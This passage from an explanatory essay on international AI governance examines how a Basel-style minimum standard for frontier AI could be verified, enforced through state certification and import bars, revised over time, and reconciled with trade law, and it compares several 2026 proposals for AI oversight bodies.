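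Each side would suspect equipment that the other had supplied. Baker and colleagues favour publishing the designs and letting both governments inspect the finished devices, which would reduce this suspicion. They also warn that if the devices could switch chips off as well as monitor them, a government could use them to disable a rival's industry. One safeguard would be to require the consent of several parties before anyone could switch chips off.

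No device can monitor a data centre that nobody has declared, so governments would have to rely on intelligence agencies, satellite images and whistleblowers to find hidden sites. Intelligence agencies don't need permission from the state they are watching, so they could start checking without an agreement. But a government that discovers a breach by spying may be unwilling to reveal its source, which makes it harder to convince other states. Hidden sites would also become harder to find as better algorithms reduced the number of chips that a dangerous model needs.

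Lack of political will is probably the biggest obstacle. Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese lawmakers have both backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. They argue that verification could ease this fear by letting each government see that its caution was not being exploited. They also note that countries cooperated quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that even enemies did so after the Cuban missile crisis.

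Bank regulators moved quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, but they already had a committee and a common capital ratio. Two governments that wanted to verify an AI agreement after a disaster could interview staff and protect whistleblowers almost at once, but they could install monitoring equipment only if someone had already built and tested it.

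## What would make an AI floor hold and rise?

Members of the Basel Committee applied its rules late, banks gamed how risk was measured, and some lending moved to firms the rules did not cover. Governments can also treat a minimum standard as all they need to do. An AI floor could fail in any of these ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Certifying states instead of developers

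*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the agreed minimum rules and show that it could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

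The minimum might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for their developers, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips (both thresholds are only examples). A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Each state's own regulator would inspect its developers, so the United States and China would not have to open their companies to an international inspectorate that might leak secrets to a rival.

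The import bars supply the penalty that was missing from the two-state game, where a state stayed strict only if the penalty for being lax was at least 2. Suppose a state's AI companies earn 1.5 from one large certified market and 0.25 from each of four small ones. If all five markets bar its products when it is lax, it loses 2.5, which is more than 2, so it does better to be strict.

But a bar also hurts the country that imposes it, because its citizens lose the product. Suppose a small market loses 0.4 this way. It would rather leave enforcement to others, and if all four small markets did so, the penalty would fall to 1.5, which is too little. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, after some notice. A small state that kept buying the products would lose its own certificate and, say, sales worth 1 in the other certified markets. Since that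 is more than the 0.4 it loses by enforcing the bar, it would enforce it.

Refusing to sell chips would pressure a state that cares little about exports, such as one that wants a powerful model for its own use. Sellers would have to agree not to undercut one another, as members of existing export control groups do for missile and chemical technology. The United States and its allies control much of the chip supply, so the threat is mainly theirs to use and would have little effect on them.

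The design depends heavily on its largest market staying in the agreement. Suppose 0.7 of the small state's sales go to that market. If it leaves, the small state would lose only the other 0.3 by dropping the standard, less than the 0.4 it costs to keep. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, they could set off such a cascade.

### What aviation and shipping can teach

The proposal borrows from two UN agencies that audit states and leave enforcement to other states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it finds that country's oversight below the ICAO standard, and China and the EU have related policies. The International Maritime Organization audits states' compliance with shipping rules, and other states can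 detain a non-compliant country's ships or turn them away.

In shipping, even a ship from a compliant state may face delays and costly inspections if it has used a non-compliant state's port, so shipowners have a reason to avoid such ports even without a ban. An AI agreement could similarly require extra tests for any model trained in an uncertified state, wherever its developer is based. Developers would then gain less by moving training runs to such states.

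Trager and colleagues point to the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO's founding treaty was signed, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft and air traffic control must explain much of this, so the fall is weak evidence of what certification alone achieved. They also cite a more relevant 2022 study, which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already support.

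The greater difference is that planes have to land and ships have to dock, while an AI model can cross a border as a download. An uncertified model may also have helped to design a car that contains no AI. Timber companies trace wood through every owner back to the forest, but customs officers would struggle to trace every use of a model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

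An import bar would work best on AI services that companies sell openly to other businesses. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, expects the same of American rules on foreign models. A government can order cloud companies not to host an unapproved model. A determined individual will still find a copy, so the order does little about criminals, but Thomas considers it worthwhile because businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

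Certification discourages delay, since a state gets no certificate until it has acted. Whether it would also prevent gaming depends on the audit. Trager and colleagues want auditors to judge results as well as laws, as reviewers of money-laundering rules already do. But a state either has a certificate or lacks one, so it gains nothing by exceeding the standard and could easily stop at the minimum.

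### A schedule for raising the floor

Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, describes how hard it is to update a worldwide standard when many nations must agree. The Basel Committee works by consensus, so the old rule stays in place until reluctant members accept a new one. A revision clause could make change the default. Suppose a technical body proposes changes every year, and they take effect unless two-thirds of the 20 member states vote against them. A state that wanted to keep the old rule would then need 13 others to join it, instead of being able to block the change alone as it can under strict consensus.

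Many technical amendments to shipping treaties already take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. States would probably not accept this procedure for an entire AI agreement, but they might for the parts that become outdated fastest, such as the computing threshold and the list of required tests. Trager and colleagues also expect the threshold to need regular adjustment as algorithms improve.

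The technical body would need a rule for deciding how far to raise the floor. It could set the floor at the median of what developers already do. Suppose five developers give outside testers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks with a new model, so the floor is 6 weeks. The two developers below it move up, but the next year's median is still 6. The median rises only when a third developer goes above 6 weeks, and developers may hold back if they know that any extra time they give will later be required. The body would therefore also have to raise the floor in response to incidents and new research.

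Thomas sees the same danger in an industry body that writes its own rules, because without pressure its best strategy is to satisfy the law once and then stop. Under Thomas's plan for the United States, a government supervisor could demand a new rule by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. No government has that power over sovereign states, so an international floor would have to rely on automatic revision.

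Fast revision also requires information that developers want to keep secret. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, regulators would have to lower the threshold, but explaining why could help rivals copy the method. Trager and colleagues suggest that the developer's home state could recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons. Other governments would then have less reason to trust the recommendation, especially if the change suited that state's companies.

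### Who should start, and what they should publish

The Group of Ten countries that created the Basel Committee held most of the world's banking capital, so a small committee could write a standard that mattered. The closest equivalent for AI would be the states that host frontier developers, above all the United States and China, but they are the hardest to bring together. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more.

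A group of friendly states could start faster, because its members would share information more readily. It might also speed up wider talks, since a government that refused to negotiate would risk letting others write the rules without it. But a group with few frontier developers could do little about models kept for internal use, because its only leverage would be access to its own markets. A group led by the United States could inspect most of the leading developers at home, but Chinese open-weight models would remain available.

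The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for whichever ten members are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI body could do the same for states with frontier developers and give other seats to states without them. Its founders might not need years to agree on its structure. In 1944, 52 governments took just over a month to negotiate the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues allow six months to agree on the structure of an AI body, which does not include the time to agree on standards.

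Members should also have to publish any departure from the floor before it takes effect, with a reason and an end date. ICAO's published audits show that states will accept some exposure of this kind. But other states can cite a published exception to justify their own, as the European Commission did with its trading rules, so an AI register would need an independent verdict on each exception within weeks. The register could also record where states exceed the floor, which Basel's reviewers give no credit for.

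### The conditions that helped Basel

The Basel Committee's founders had advantages that negotiators on AI mostly lack. Bank failures had already frightened governments, which agreed on what a banking crisis looked like and wanted to avoid another. Banks faced commercial pressure to comply because investors and foreign regulators looked at their capital ratios. Powerful members wanted a standard, and a permanent secretariat kept the work moving between meetings. Even so, the Committee took nearly 14 years from its creation to produce the first capital accord.

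By December 2026, AI had produced early failures, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but governments still disagreed about which dangers mattered most. Customers can buy from a leading developer without asking whether it meets any common standard. Some of the danger also comes from people who want to cause harm, and an agreement among regulators and companies will not restrain them the way it can restrain a bank.

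These are good reasons to doubt that a detailed, Basel-style standard for AI could come soon, and if agreement takes a decade, nobody should count on the standard to slow development in the meantime. But they are weaker reasons not to begin. Through their early work, the Basel Committee's members learned to trust one another and settled who supervised whom, which made the later accord possible. Voluntary AI standards could also make a later agreement possible by training specialists and settling an agenda, provided that governments do not mistake them for a floor.

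### Four proposals from 2026

Singapore's proposal is the broadest and least detailed. At the UN on 26 September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged states to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) compares it to the UN climate convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions. Balakrishnan also suggested a body to set common technical standards and wanted every state to have a meaningful stake. That week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models.

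Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants the United States to lead. Under the plan he published on 14 July, developers would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The plan is based on FINRA, an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that developers would take part voluntarily at first, and that review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

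Other company leaders wanted different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries, similar to the one Trager and colleagues designed.

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own Standards Authority, which would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hoped to launch the authority by the end of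 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The remaining proposal concerns online safety. In *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, Bennett (2026) responds to the scandal over fake nude images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, when national regulators mostly acted separately. Bennett, a former official at the British communications regulator, wants a committee like the Basel Committee, in which regulators agree on when companies should assess risks and how to judge the results. They would also share intelligence about companies they all supervise. The committee would not make laws or issue fines.

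| Proposal | How binding it would be | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention | Binding on states that ratify it, probably with general duties at first | States that do not ratify |
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the United States | Other governments, unless they get seats; developers that avoid the American market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Binding only as far as members agree; enforcement powers not yet announced | Governments, and developers that do not join |
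| Basel-style committee for online safety | No powers of its own; members use their national laws | Countries without an online safety regulator |

Hassabis's body would have the clearest penalty, because a developer that refused a review could eventually lose the American market. But the plan is a national rule with foreign effects and commits no other state to a minimum. The Standards Authority could revise its tests fastest, but nothing announced so far would stop a member from leaving when a test became expensive. A UN convention could commit states to one another, though so many states would be slow to agree.

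Two regulators can apply the same written rule very differently, as they have with failing banks, and a treaty could miss this problem. Bennett's committee would do most to address it, because shared case files would expose the differences. AI regulators could begin such meetings under laws they already have. But the EU has the only dedicated regulator with strong powers over frontier models, so few committee members could act on what they learned.

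### Who pays, and who is left out

Large companies could capture any of these bodies. Many of the people whom Hassabis's plan would regulate welcomed it. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and reports that Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Their approval suggests that they expected to find the rules acceptable. That does not make the plan bad, since companies may sincerely want to stop rivals from cutting corners.

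Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when the issuers of securities paid for the ratings. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. Thomas would accept industry money and rely on a board where independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. A government supervisor would decide which developers the rules covered. A levy on computing providers would supply the budget, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its contribution.

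Thomas's levy is weaker protection than it looks, because some of the largest computing providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. Nguyen and colleagues' separation is safer if someone else will pay. They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Without guaranteed access, even a fully independent board could examine only what developers chose to show it.

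Few poorer states could afford a laboratory that tests frontier models, and the rest would have little influence over a standard written by the states that can. Trager and colleagues propose letting a state ask the international organization to monitor its companies on its behalf. Aviation offers a precedent for practical help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

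Most poor states have no frontier developer to inspect, so monitoring may not be their main burden. If they joined, they would have to bar AI from uncertified countries, even if it was the cheapest available. If they stayed out, they could lose access to chips. A fair agreement would have to offer them affordable certified models and a share of the votes. Some African organisations want more than outside help. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that a new centre in Eswatini aims to reduce dependence on external assessments.

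### Would trade law allow import bars?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state restrict trade to protect life, health or its essential security, but not as disguised protection for its own companies. A WTO panel may weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think import bars would probably be allowed if they reduced risk and followed an international standard. They admit it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all.

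The hardest requirement to satisfy seems to be that no milder measure is available. If a developer in an uncertified state passed every test that certified states require of their own companies, its government could argue that testing the product would protect buyers as well as banning it. Certified states could reply that a test reveals little about how the developer handles internal models, which only its home regulator can inspect. They would strengthen their case by admitting individual products after extra tests. They would also need to open membership to any state that met the standard, because a rule written by a few allies to exclude one rival would look like protectionism.

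### American opposition

President Trump opposes a federal AI statute, so an agreement that requires new American law has poor prospects for now. Other states could begin without the United States by making access to their markets conditional on meeting the floor, but they would lack the US government's power over internal models and chips. They could also lose access to American models if Washington retaliated.

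The first Basel accord suggests a more promising route, because American banks that expected stricter rules at home wanted foreign rivals to face them too. If Hassabis's body became mandatory, American developers would have a similar reason to support a floor abroad. The voluntary Joint Commitment does not yet give them that reason.

Foreign governments would also want something in return for accepting American tests. Google has suggested mutual recognition, with each country testing its own developers. Thomas expects this to be the lasting solution for foreign models. It would spare developers repeated tests but reward leniency, since a developer approved by the most lenient regulator could sell everywhere. Mutual recognition would be safe only if countries agreed on a minimum standard for the tests and had some way to check how regulators respond when a model fails.

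### One mistake everywhere

Romano warns that a common rule can spread the same mistake around the world. Before 2008, the Basel rules required $40 of capital for a $1,000 mortgage, but only $16 for $1,000 of highly rated mortgage-backed securities. A bank could therefore hold $2,500 of these securities with the capital required for one $1,000 mortgage. Banks in many countries bought them, so the American housing crash damaged banks outside the United States too.

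Banks held more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which supports Romano's explanation. Romano accepts that banks might have followed one another anyway. National rules were also partly to blame, because American regulators had separately allowed banks to rely on credit ratings. But a worldwide standard gave banks everywhere a reason to buy the same securities.

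If every country relied on one AI safety test, developers would train their models to pass it, and anything the test missed would reach every market. Suppose a test fails to detect a dangerous model 30% of the time. The model would get past five states 30% of the time if they all used the same test, but only about 0.2% of the time if they used five independent tests, each with that failure rate. Real tests would overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. States would also have to share a bad result quickly.

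Romano proposes keeping the common standard, updating it regularly, and letting a state depart from it if other members approve the alternative and keep watching its effects. Regulators could then compare results and learn which approach works better. For AI, members might approve one another's weaker rules as a favour, so a state should have to show that its alternative protects other countries at least as well as the rule it replaces.

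A floor leaves more room for variety than a uniform rule does. Members could agree on a small set of required tests and each add at least one of their own, kept secret from developers. When one of these extra tests exposed a danger that the required tests had missed, the technical body could add that test to the required set at the next revision.
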